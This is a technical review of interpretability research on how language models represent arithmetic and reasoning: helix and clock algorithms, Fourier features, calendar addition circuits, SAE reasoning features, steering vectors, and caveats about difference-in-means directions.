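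Neel Nanda and colleagues found a method of this kind, called the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained only on addition with wrap-around. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting values can lead it to learn a quite different algorithm from the same data, or to run several in parallel. A circle in a large language model therefore suggests how the model calculates but doesn't prove it.

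### 37 + 15 on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in three general-purpose models. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was 80.5% accurate, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The researchers approximated the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

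The nine numbers in the brackets are a itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods T. Each of the nine columns of the matrix C is a direction in activation space, and the nine numbers are the amounts of each direction to add. With only one period, the activation would trace a helix as a increased, going round a circle while moving steadily along a line. The full version has four circles that share one line.

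To add 37 and 15, the model has to add their angles on each circle. The angle for a number a is 360° × a/T, less any full turns.

| Period T | Angle for 37 | Angle for 15 | Angle for the sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | the remainder after dividing by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | the last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 54° | 187.2° | the answer is 52 |

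The other circles are needed because neighbouring numbers such as 51, 52 and 53 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the last one, so a small error there would give the wrong answer. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The last circle therefore only has to place the answer near 52, and those with shorter periods can rule out 51 and 53.

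Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix most thoroughly in GPT-J. They ran the model on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21 points on average, which is 86% of the 8.34 points gained by substituting the different number's real activation. Nine principal components raised the score by 6.13 points, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

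The helix worked nearly as well for subtracting 23 from a number, but for multiplying by 1.5 it had only 66% of the full effect and did worse than the principal components. GPT-J probably has other information about numbers that the nine directions leave out.

In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may add somewhat differently.

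### Waves, rules of thumb and lookup tables

In an earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it was 99.7% accurate. They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different periods, to examine which answers each part of the model favoured. Long waves give the rough size of the answer, and short waves give its exact remainder when divided by a small number. For 15 + 93, long waves favour numbers near 108, while a wave of period 2 favours even numbers.

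The model needs both short and long waves. Removing the short waves from all the attention and perceptron outputs reduced accuracy to 27%, and removing the long waves reduced it to 6%. The errors also fit this explanation. Without long waves in the perceptrons, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but found that all the models' addition errors were multiples of 10. This is weak evidence that the models use the same method, since a person who forgets to carry a 1 makes the same kind of error.

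In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and found a less orderly process. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others may respond because 226 is even. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule, and the correct answer gets the highest total. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorised list of sums. For each of the four arithmetic operations, they matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule.

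In 2025, Anthropic traced how its Claude 3.5 Haiku model does several simple tasks. A review of the paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes Claude as adding with learned rules and lookup tables. For instance, one feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

These accounts overlap a good deal. A rule about even numbers uses the same information as the circle with period 2, Claude's rule about 6 and 9 uses last digits (period 10), and a rule about answers between 150 and 180 uses size. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rose and fell with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced these inputs with values calculated from the periods, the model kept about 75% of its performance. A neuron that seems to follow a narrow rule when studied on its own can therefore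 still be part of a Clock.

Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of a more complex mechanism made up of many independent rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark see one procedure. The studies also disagree about where the exact remainders come from. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, removing short waves from the perceptrons barely changed accuracy (98.1%), while removing them from attention lowered it to 78.4%. In GPT-J, the remainders come mostly from the perceptrons. The difference could come from the models themselves or from the extra training that GPT-2 XL received.

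None of the studies measures the share of accuracy that its account explains in quite the same way.

| Account | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short waves | GPT-2 XL, after extra training | remove all short waves, or all long ones | accuracy falls from 99.7% to 27.1%, or to 5.9% |
| Helix | GPT-J | replace a number's activation with its helix | 86% of the effect of the real activation |
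| Bag of heuristics | Llama 3 8B | silence the neurons for one rule | accuracy on problems covered by the rule falls by 29 points on average, from 95% |

Large drops in accuracy show that a model needs the removed parts, but they don't show that the account is complete. Nikankin and colleagues also kept a network of attention heads and perceptrons intact and replaced the output of everything else with its average. The score of the correct answer stayed at 96% of its usual level. This locates the arithmetic within the model, but the figure applies to the whole network, so it doesn't establish that narrow rules explain 96% of the arithmetic.

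### How Llama adds days and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) combined the two lines of research by studying how Llama 3.1 8B adds days, months and hours. The model represents these on circles, but it doesn't seem to add by rotating them. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Similarly, Thursday plus five days would become 4 + 5 = 9, and then Tuesday.

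The best evidence comes from copying activations between problems. The researchers took the part of the activation that held the result of a question about months and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. When the question asked which month is six months after August (month 8), the model tended to answer 14, and it never answered with a month. It gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The reverse also worked, and copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months led the model to answer February.

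The model's mistakes fit this account too. Llama was 100% accurate when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% accurate when it had to continue past December. If it were moving around a circle, passing December would be no harder than passing June. Even when it got a question wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum (30). Copying the activation into an ordinary addition problem revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Most of the difficulty seems to come from converting the sum back into a month.

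The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's perceptron. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle for that period.

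Each neuron in this type of perceptron multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, on problems about days, months or hours, one reading responded to the starting point and the other to the amount to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the two. It could also provide the products that a Clock needs, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J.

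Each of the 28 neurons has a narrow function, as the heuristics account would predict, but they work together and are used across several subjects. Nikankin and colleagues had found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation. These findings are compatible if Llama models use partly separate neurons for addition and multiplication but the same neurons to add numbers and months.

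*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this circuit's algorithm as general and reliable, and cites it as a reason to trust the model on new addition problems. That description may be fair for the addition itself, but it is too generous for the whole task because the model often makes mistakes when the count goes past December.

The account is also least certain for weekdays. In one experiment, the model seemed to count Monday as 5, while in another the results were most consistent when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. They are confident that the 28 neurons help to add days, but don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. They studied only addition in one model, so other models may do it differently.

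These findings are consistent with the earlier experiments on circles. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, where Llama 3.1 also has a circle. The addition happens later, at the last token. The answer had begun to emerge there by layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

### Is a circle still linear?

Olah uses "linear" in a wider sense, in which a circle in a plane still counts as linear if it combines with other properties by addition. Engels and colleagues agree, and say their paper's title refers only to the number of dimensions. They propose that an activation is still a sum of many small parts, but that each part may have several directions and several numbers instead of one of each.

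The experiments support much of this wider hypothesis. Researchers could change the day by altering a small subspace, and the groups of addition neurons write along perpendicular directions. Linear probes can read the position on a number circle, but this takes two probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Strength and content also seem to be separate. In the SAE clusters for days, months and years, the largest principal component was an intensity that set the radius, so an activation can be stronger and still represent the same day.

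Some representations may not fit even the wider sense. Lee and colleagues list work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on a recurrent network in which token positions lie in concentric layers. There, an activation's length helps to identify an item instead of measuring how strongly it is present, so scaling the activation could change its meaning. Recurrent networks are an older type, though, and most language models now use a different design.

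The wider sense doesn't give anyone reading or steering a model the convenience of a single direction. One probe is still enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the day is Monday, with a cut-off between 0.62 and 1. It could also give all seven days different scores if its direction were slightly off Monday's. The scores below are for an offset of 12.9 degrees.

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
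|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

But Sunday now comes between Tuesday and Wednesday. Some days are also only 0.19 apart, compared with at least 0.87 on the circle, so a little noise would be enough to mix them up.

A single steering vector does worse. Moving five days forward from Thursday (−0.90, 0.43) to Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) requires adding (1.52, 0.35). Adding the same vector to Monday (1, 0) gives (2.52, 0.35), which is only 8 degrees from Monday, but the correct answer is Saturday. Averaging over all seven days doesn't help. The starting days and the answers are the same seven points, so the difference between their means is zero.

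Feucht and colleagues could steer the sum in Llama, but they had to calculate a new position on each circle, using six directions for weekdays and ten for months. They also had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and steering still mostly failed on some prompts, such as three months after January. Adding the same vector to every prompt was enough for refusal, but the right change for a sum depends on where the activation already is.

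## Is there a direction for reasoning in mathematics and code?

Researchers steering Llama's answers to addition problems had to calculate a different change for each problem, which suggests that no single direction contains the arithmetic. Yet several groups have reported directions for reasoning in general, and adding some of them makes models solve more problems. If reasoning did lie along a single direction, it would resemble refusal and sentiment in that respect.

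Whether there is a direction for reasoning depends largely on what the direction is supposed to do. Suppose a model has to calculate a baker's takings from selling 37 loaves in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, at £2 each. It could immediately output a number that resembles the answer to a similar problem, or it could enter a reasoning *mode* and start working the answer out. Along the way it might write "Wait, let me check that", a *habit* of many reasoning models. It also has to carry out the *steps*, computing 37 + 15 = 52 and 52 × 2 = 104. A direction could control the mode or the habit without containing anything about 52 or 104.

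### Working it out or remembering it

The strongest evidence for a single direction comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared questions that need reasoning, such as the value of (5 + 2) × 3, with questions that need only recall, such as the capital of the United States. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question. Hong and colleagues studied the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

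In all eight models, most reasoning questions fell on one side and most recall questions on the other. The same direction separated them in physics and mathematics, in multiple-choice and open questions, and in English and Chinese. It also reflected how much reasoning a question required. GPT-4o rated this from 0 to 1 for each question in a broad exam, and the rank correlation between its ratings and the projections was 0.840 in Llama and 0.752 in Mistral.

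Two standard sets of programming tasks fell near the boundary between the groups. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that coding needs both reasoning and recall. It could also mean that a direction computed mostly from other kinds of questions misses what is distinctive about code.

The researchers then steered the base models by adding the direction for reasoning questions. They chose the steering strength using separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after steering.

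| Model | Exam questions that need reasoning | Maths word problems | Maths word problems in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

The gains range from zero to 15.5 percentage points, and half of them are 1.2 points or less. Subtracting the direction helped with recall questions, by as much as 12.6 points for Gemma on the exam. For example, when asked how fast a sound wave would travel at four times the frequency, Llama reasoned through the question and answered a quarter of the speed. After the researchers steered it away from reasoning, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on the frequency.

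Llama had also wrongly answered 184 exam questions whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Moving them to the side that matched the rating corrected 21% of the answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 184 answers were already wrong, so any disturbance could only have raised the score.

A more convincing test changed the numbers in the maths word problems so that a model could not simply remember the answers. Subtracting the direction reduced accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and a slight subtraction improved accuracy on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the original problems in training. The results are consistent with the direction switching a model between working out an answer and remembering one.

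These experiments measure the mode at the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its answer, so the projection there gives little evidence of whether the model can carry out the steps. OLMo 2 solved only 11.5% of the word problems, yet its reasoning questions mostly lay on the reasoning side too. GPT-4o's ratings also depended only on the question, so a model that recognised hard questions but couldn't solve them could produce the same correlation. Hong and colleagues mostly used problems with short answers and don't know whether the direction would help with long chains of thought.

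### Doubting, exploring and checking

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning inside the chain of thought. They studied the Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. They compared R1's chains of thought with formal solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the chains and seemed to signal doubt, exploration or reflection. They then scored 65,536 SAE features by how much of their activity fell within a few tokens of these words, favouring features that responded to many of the ten. After inspecting the top 200 by hand, they kept 46.

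The researchers tested each of the 46 features by adding its direction to the activations at twice its maximum normal strength. On 500 maths problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the model's answers, on two more sets of questions. Seven of these ten improved results fairly consistently.

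The largest gain was on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 correct answers out of 30. Different features gave the best results on the 500 maths problems (a gain of 2.2 points) and on graduate-level science questions (4 points). Picking the best of ten features after seeing their scores makes each gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new questions.

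Longer reasoning does not fully explain the gains. The feature that lengthened the reasoning most increased the token count by 20.5% on the 500 maths problems but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. The feature with the largest gain on AIME made the reasoning slightly shorter.

Galichin and colleagues mainly measured a set of habits, since they chose the features by the words around them. When asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the model gave the same correct answer with and without steering, but with steering it wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,500 and wrote that it had covered all the bases. Such habits may well help a model catch mistakes. None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE trained on the base Llama model, but Hong and colleagues found their direction in base models, so the mode and the habits probably have different origins.

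Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 write each solution once in prose and once in symbols. They chose SAE features by ranking how differently each responded to the two versions, rather than by using a list of words. This removes features for commas and sentence breaks, which are about equally active in both. Two of the remaining features responded to statements about how variables are related and to numerical expressions.

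Amplifying one feature at a time raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on the dataset from which the researchers had drawn the 100 problems they used to find the features. On a set of medium-difficulty competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 21.5%, Gemma 2 9B fell slightly, and only the model trained to imitate R1 improved, by 1.7 points. Amplifying features also lengthened the answers that were originally shortest. The features seem to encourage a mathematical way of writing, which helps most when the model can already do the mathematics.

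### Reasoning features and a noisy coffee machine

Researchers who look for reasoning features by comparing reasoning text with other text may only find features that respond to how reasoning is worded. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, using a strict definition. A genuine reasoning feature must be much more active on reasoning text than on other text. It must also stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases like "therefore", and stay active on reasoning rewritten in a different style.

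The researchers worked with six models and 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. In each configuration, they took the 100 SAE features that best separated the reasoning text from ordinary web text. They measured the separation by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, which is medium to large by the usual conventions.

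They then looked up which tokens activated each feature most, such as "wait", "but" or "let", and inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried several methods, from placing three tokens at the start to inserting short phrases, and classified each feature by the strongest effect any method produced. In every configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. These percentages include effects as weak as d = 0.2. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects, with a d of 0.8 or more.

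Ma and colleagues examined 248 features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, up to 20 per main configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated each feature and had it guess what the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, for up to ten rounds. One kind was text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its maximum activity. The other was a rewrite of real reasoning that kept the content but left the feature below a twentieth of its maximum.

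None of the 248 features passed, and the procedure labelled 236 of them false leads with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". In an example from Ma and colleagues, a complaint that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise" can activate a supposed reasoning feature, while a short argument about rational numbers in an unfamiliar style can fail to activate it.

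The insertion test is strong evidence that many of these features respond to wording. The result for the other 248 is harder to judge, because a capable model with ten attempts could probably find exceptions to almost any description of a feature. A sentiment feature, for example, might also fail on a warm review written in unusual enough language. So the result shows that none of these features tracks reasoning reliably, but it doesn't show that reasoning features are less reliable than others.

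One of the SAEs in the study was Galichin and colleagues' own. In that SAE, 77% of the candidate features responded to inserted tokens when the reasoning text was mathematical, and 59% when it was more general. The candidates came from the comparison with web text, so they may not include Galichin and colleagues' 46 features. Sensitivity to words would hardly discredit those 46 anyway, since Galichin and colleagues selected them for it. A direction that makes a model write "wait" can lead it to check its work without representing the check itself.

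Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B along the three features that best separated the two kinds of text. None improved its results, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The paper's summary describes the changes as minimal, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering at that strength probably disrupted the model's answers, so this experiment provides little evidence of what the features represent.

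### Why a sparse autoencoder might keep "wait" and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically how an SAE could favour a word over the reasoning around it. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which is present with strength a. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, v₂ to vₖ, and all k directions are at right angles to each other. The average squared length of g is 1, so b sets the size of the varying part, however many directions it covers.

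Suppose an SAE's dictionary W contains exactly these k directions. A common form of SAE chooses strengths z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared error and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, ignoring their signs. The number λ sets the penalty for using many or large strengths. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength has its own simple solution. It equals the activation's projection on that direction, moved towards zero by λ/2. If the projection is smaller than λ/2, the strength is zero.

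The cue loses λ/2 only once, but the varying part loses up to that much in every one of its directions. Its projection on each is also small, typically b/√(k − 1). The theorem gives an upper limit on the average squared length of what survives:

E‖z₂:ₖ‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

Here z₂:ₖ contains the strengths for all directions except the cue, E is the average, and u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical projection. As the number of directions rises, u rises and the limit falls exponentially.

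For example, with a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2, so the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8 however many other directions there are. The varying part weakens much more.

| Directions in the varying part | Typical projection on each | u | Most that the SAE keeps, as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 5.4% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.007% |

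The cue and the varying part started at the same size, so the difference comes entirely from how widely each is spread. A model could therefore represent much about its reasoning that an SAE would discard.

But the theorem assumes that reasoning is spread evenly over many directions, so it can't be evidence for that claim. If each piece of reasoning used only a few directions strongly, the SAE could keep them. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's model as deliberately simplified and use it to motivate their tests. They also point out that their experiments don't rule out a representation distributed over many features.

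### Taking away the second thoughts

If habits such as checking were the same thing as reasoning, removing them should ruin a model's answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, came close to testing this. They trained an SAE, without labels, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to 500 maths problems, using the activation at the break after each step. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) or something else.

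The SAE features for reflection lay close together, as did those for backtracking, and the two groups overlapped. Features for all the other steps were scattered. This seems to match the proposed split, with habits in compact regions and the rest of the reasoning spread out, though a category for everything else would probably be scattered anyway.

The researchers averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction. On AIME 2025, another 30-question competition, the model normally wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps. Doubling the activation's component along the direction raised this to 131.0, and removing the component lowered it to 73.6. One direction is enough to produce more reflection, but about four-fifths remained without it. The direction also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions, although the SAE was trained only on mathematics.

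A vector that made the model more confident about its next word had a larger effect, reducing reflection from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell only from 23.3% to 20.0%, or from seven correct answers to six. But with so few correct answers at the start, a moderate loss of ability could easily have gone undetected.

These interventions were in the model's last layer, just before it scores possible next tokens, so they could only change which word came next. Fewer steps began with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more began with numbers, much as if someone had edited the first word of each step by hand. The rest of the change came from the model continuing from that altered text.

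### Separate directions for separate kinds of logic

Reasoning could also have several directions because it comes in several kinds. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction chooses the most plausible explanation. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction for each. They gave models the same problem with a helpful prompt and an unhelpful one, and kept the cases where only the helpful prompt led to a correct answer. They averaged the activations over each response, trained a linear probe to separate successes from failures, and used the probe's weights as the direction.

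The cosines between the three directions were mostly close to zero. Wang and Lei conclude that models represent the three kinds of reasoning largely independently. However, the problems for each kind came from a different dataset with its own format, which alone could produce different directions. Probe weights can also have cosines near zero even when the probes give similar results, as Ying and colleagues found for truth.

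Steering suggests that the three directions have more in common than their cosines imply. Steering with any one of them raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths word problems from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%. Wang and Lei then retrained the directions to be more similar while keeping each close to its own set of SAE features. The new directions steered slightly better than the originals, so the directions evidently don't have to be at right angles to work.

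The gains also depended on how Llama generated its answers. When it always used the most likely next token, steering raised its accuracy on abduction from 32.3% to 39.2%. When it sampled its answers instead, average accuracy over five attempts rose only from 39.0% to 39.1%. Wang and Lei excluded unfinished answers when calculating accuracy for deduction and abduction, so some of the change could reflect which answers they counted.

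Because these activations come from the whole response, they could in principle include the steps. But the words that each direction made more likely look like habits of expression: "therefore" and "since" for deduction, and "likely" and "more plausible" for abduction. Ma and colleagues warn about cues like these.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, offer more direct evidence that useful information is spread out. They gave two small Pythia models maths word problems, either alone or after three examples solved step by step. They then copied the activations of SAE features from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

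In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, copying features helped, and randomly chosen features often helped more than those that differed most between the runs. In one comparison, copying random features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 4.3, while copying the features that differed most raised it by 1.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that the information is widely distributed among moderately active features. In the 70-million-parameter model, copying did not reliably help.

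The result shows that the largest differences aren't the most useful ones, but it is less clear that the benefit needs many features. In the larger model with a larger SAE dictionary, copying just two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, and copying more added little. The researchers also trained a separate SAE for each type of prompt, so features with the same index may not correspond, in which case some of the copying would have mixed unrelated directions.

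The experiment also changed only the activation at the prompt's last token in the second layer, before the model had written any steps. It therefore tests how worked examples prepare a model to answer, which is closer to the reasoning mode than to the reasoning steps.

### Small vectors in place of reasoning training

Reinforcement learning produces reasoning models by having a model attempt many problems and adjusting its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Normally this can change all of the model's parameters. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training one steering vector per layer, with everything else fixed, matches full training on standard mathematics benchmarks.

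In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, one vector per layer would come to only about 131,000 numbers, or less than 0.002% of the parameters. These vectors are still not a single direction, since each layer has its own. Training also optimizes them to improve the answers, so they need not match any direction the model normally uses to represent reasoning.

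A fixed vector can't contain the steps of a particular solution, because the model adds the same numbers for every problem. The rest of the network has to compute those steps, but the vector can affect whether it does. Suppose part of a later layer takes an intermediate result x, which is always between 0 and 3, and outputs x − 3 if that is positive and zero otherwise. Without the vector, the output is always zero. If the vector adds 3 to every x, the output becomes x, and later layers can use it.

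*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* similarly concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has rather than creating new ones. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which traces how vectors trained this way act inside a model, also states that steering vectors are widely regarded as amplifiers of existing computations.

The benchmark scores combine all three parts of reasoning, so final accuracy alone can't show whether a model improved because it starts reasoning more often, checks its work more, or makes fewer errors in individual steps. Still, since the small vectors succeeded, training probably didn't have to build the steps from scratch for these benchmarks. This conclusion may not hold for harder material, and according to the same paper, other tasks and model sizes may need more capacity than steering vectors have.

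Image and video generators show a similar pattern. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), training only steering vectors with reinforcement learning improved an image generator more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. When a generator had instead learned from example pictures, a more flexible adjustment of the same size recovered more of the improvement than steering vectors did. The reason may be that steering vectors are better at bringing out what a model can already do than at adding new content. These results don't show whether the same contrast holds for mathematical reasoning in language models.

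### Code

The evidence is thinner for code than for mathematics, and most of it concerns properties of the code that a model writes. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for SAE directions that distinguish correct from incorrect programs and found some that reliably predict when code is wrong. Steering could correct some errors, but it also damaged some correct code. The directions continued to work after instruction tuning.

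Correctness is a property of the result, so a direction can mark a program as wrong without containing the steps needed to fix it. The mixed results of steering are consistent with this. Tahimic and Cheng also found that successful programs depended more on the model's attention to the test cases in the prompt than on its attention to the problem description. A direction for correctness may therefore partly reflect how well a program matches those test cases.

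*GeoMathCode* (Zhang, Dai and Freitas, 2026) studied models that solve geometry problems by alternating between written reasoning and Python code that draws a diagram. The activations for written steps and code steps formed clearly separate groups. This is weak evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, because the researchers took the activations at markers that announce the type of the next step, and each type has its own marker. The direction between the groups could distinguish only the markers, or at most the mode the model is about to enter.

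The best model scored 0.55 when it wrote code and 0.54 when it didn't. The code evidently contributed little to solving these problems, so directions found in it are unlikely to reveal how the model solved them. However, the code only drew diagrams, and a program that calculated the answer could contribute much more.

In code, a linear classifier could distinguish broad types of syntax, such as loops, function calls and variable assignments, as well as different function calls. Loops overlapped with the other types, as expected, since a loop also assigns values and often calls functions. In deeper layers, a classifier that relied on the nearest examples became less accurate, while the linear one stayed more accurate. Functions with similar purposes, such as plotting, had moved closer together there but still differed along some directions. So linear representations seem to capture the grammar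 of code fairly well.

The same study shows why it is hard to say how many directions the reasoning steps use. The researchers applied two measures of how widely the activations vary, and further training on worked solutions raised one and lowered the other. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the measures are

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) and intrinsic dimension = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

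The effective rank and the intrinsic dimension both equal 2 when two directions each have half of the variation. If one direction instead has 80% and twenty others have 1% each, the effective rank rises to 3.0, because it gives more weight to the many small directions, while the intrinsic dimension falls to 1.6, because it depends mostly on the largest. Training could therefore concentrate the reasoning steps along a few main directions while adding variation in many minor ones.

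Following a program that sets x to 3 and then adds 2 means keeping track of the value of x, just as the baker problem depends on keeping track of 52. Researchers could test whether a model does this along a direction by changing its representation of x from 3 to 7 partway through and checking whether it predicts 9 instead of 5. They could test data types similarly, by changing the representation of a number to that of a piece of text and checking whether the model then predicts different operations. For addition in ordinary text, such interventions revealed helices and groups of cooperating neurons. Finding a direction for correct code or for loops doesn't show whether models run programs in a similar way.

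## Does the method of looking produce the difference?

Researchers usually study refusal by comparing two groups of requests, and they count any refusal as a success. When they study arithmetic, they follow one of many possible numbers through the model and count only the right answer. These methods might make refusal look simpler than arithmetic even if a model represented both in the same way. However, they explain only part of the difference between refusal and arithmetic.

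### Averages of two groups

A difference in means always produces a single vector. If a researcher divided a set of film reviews by tossing a coin, the average activations of the two groups would still differ slightly, and that difference would have a direction. Even if a property is spread across several directions, the method gives only one vector. Suppose praise for the acting adds (2, 0) to an activation and praise for the plot adds (0, 2). If half of the good reviews praise the acting and half praise the plot, the difference in means is (1, 1), although no single review shifts the activation in that direction.

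Researchers can detect this by checking whether individual examples agree with the average. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) did so for 46 vision models, which turn images into vectors, in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They paired similar images that differed in one respect, such as pictures of two and three raised fingers, and measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. For the change from two to three, agreement was above chance in every case when the average came from the same type of image as the pair. When the average came from another type, such as handwritten digits, agreement was above chance in only 46.9% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 97.8% and 18.3%.

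A researcher who had only pictures of fingers would have found a direction for this change and had no reason to doubt that it was general. This mistake may be less likely with language, because "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" share a word, while a picture of three fingers has little in common with a picture of the digit.

This weakness doesn't undermine the main result on refusal. Wang and colleagues tried subspaces of up to five dimensions, and one direction still gave nearly all the control over refusals of harmful requests.

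### Yes-or-no labels

A comparison of averages can find at most one dimension fewer than the number of labels. Two averages always lie on a line, so a study that only separates refused requests from answered ones can't find a second dimension this way. The averages for the seven days of the week can span up to six dimensions.

The choice of labels can therefore make the same representation look simple or complicated. On the circle of weekdays, the difference in means between the weekend and the other five days gives the direction (0.22, −0.97). Saturday and Sunday each project to 0.90 on it, Monday and Friday to 0.22, and the other three days to negative values. Someone who asked only about weekends would report a clean single direction. Similarly, refusal and emotion looked less simple once researchers divided refusal into eleven kinds and emotion into 171.

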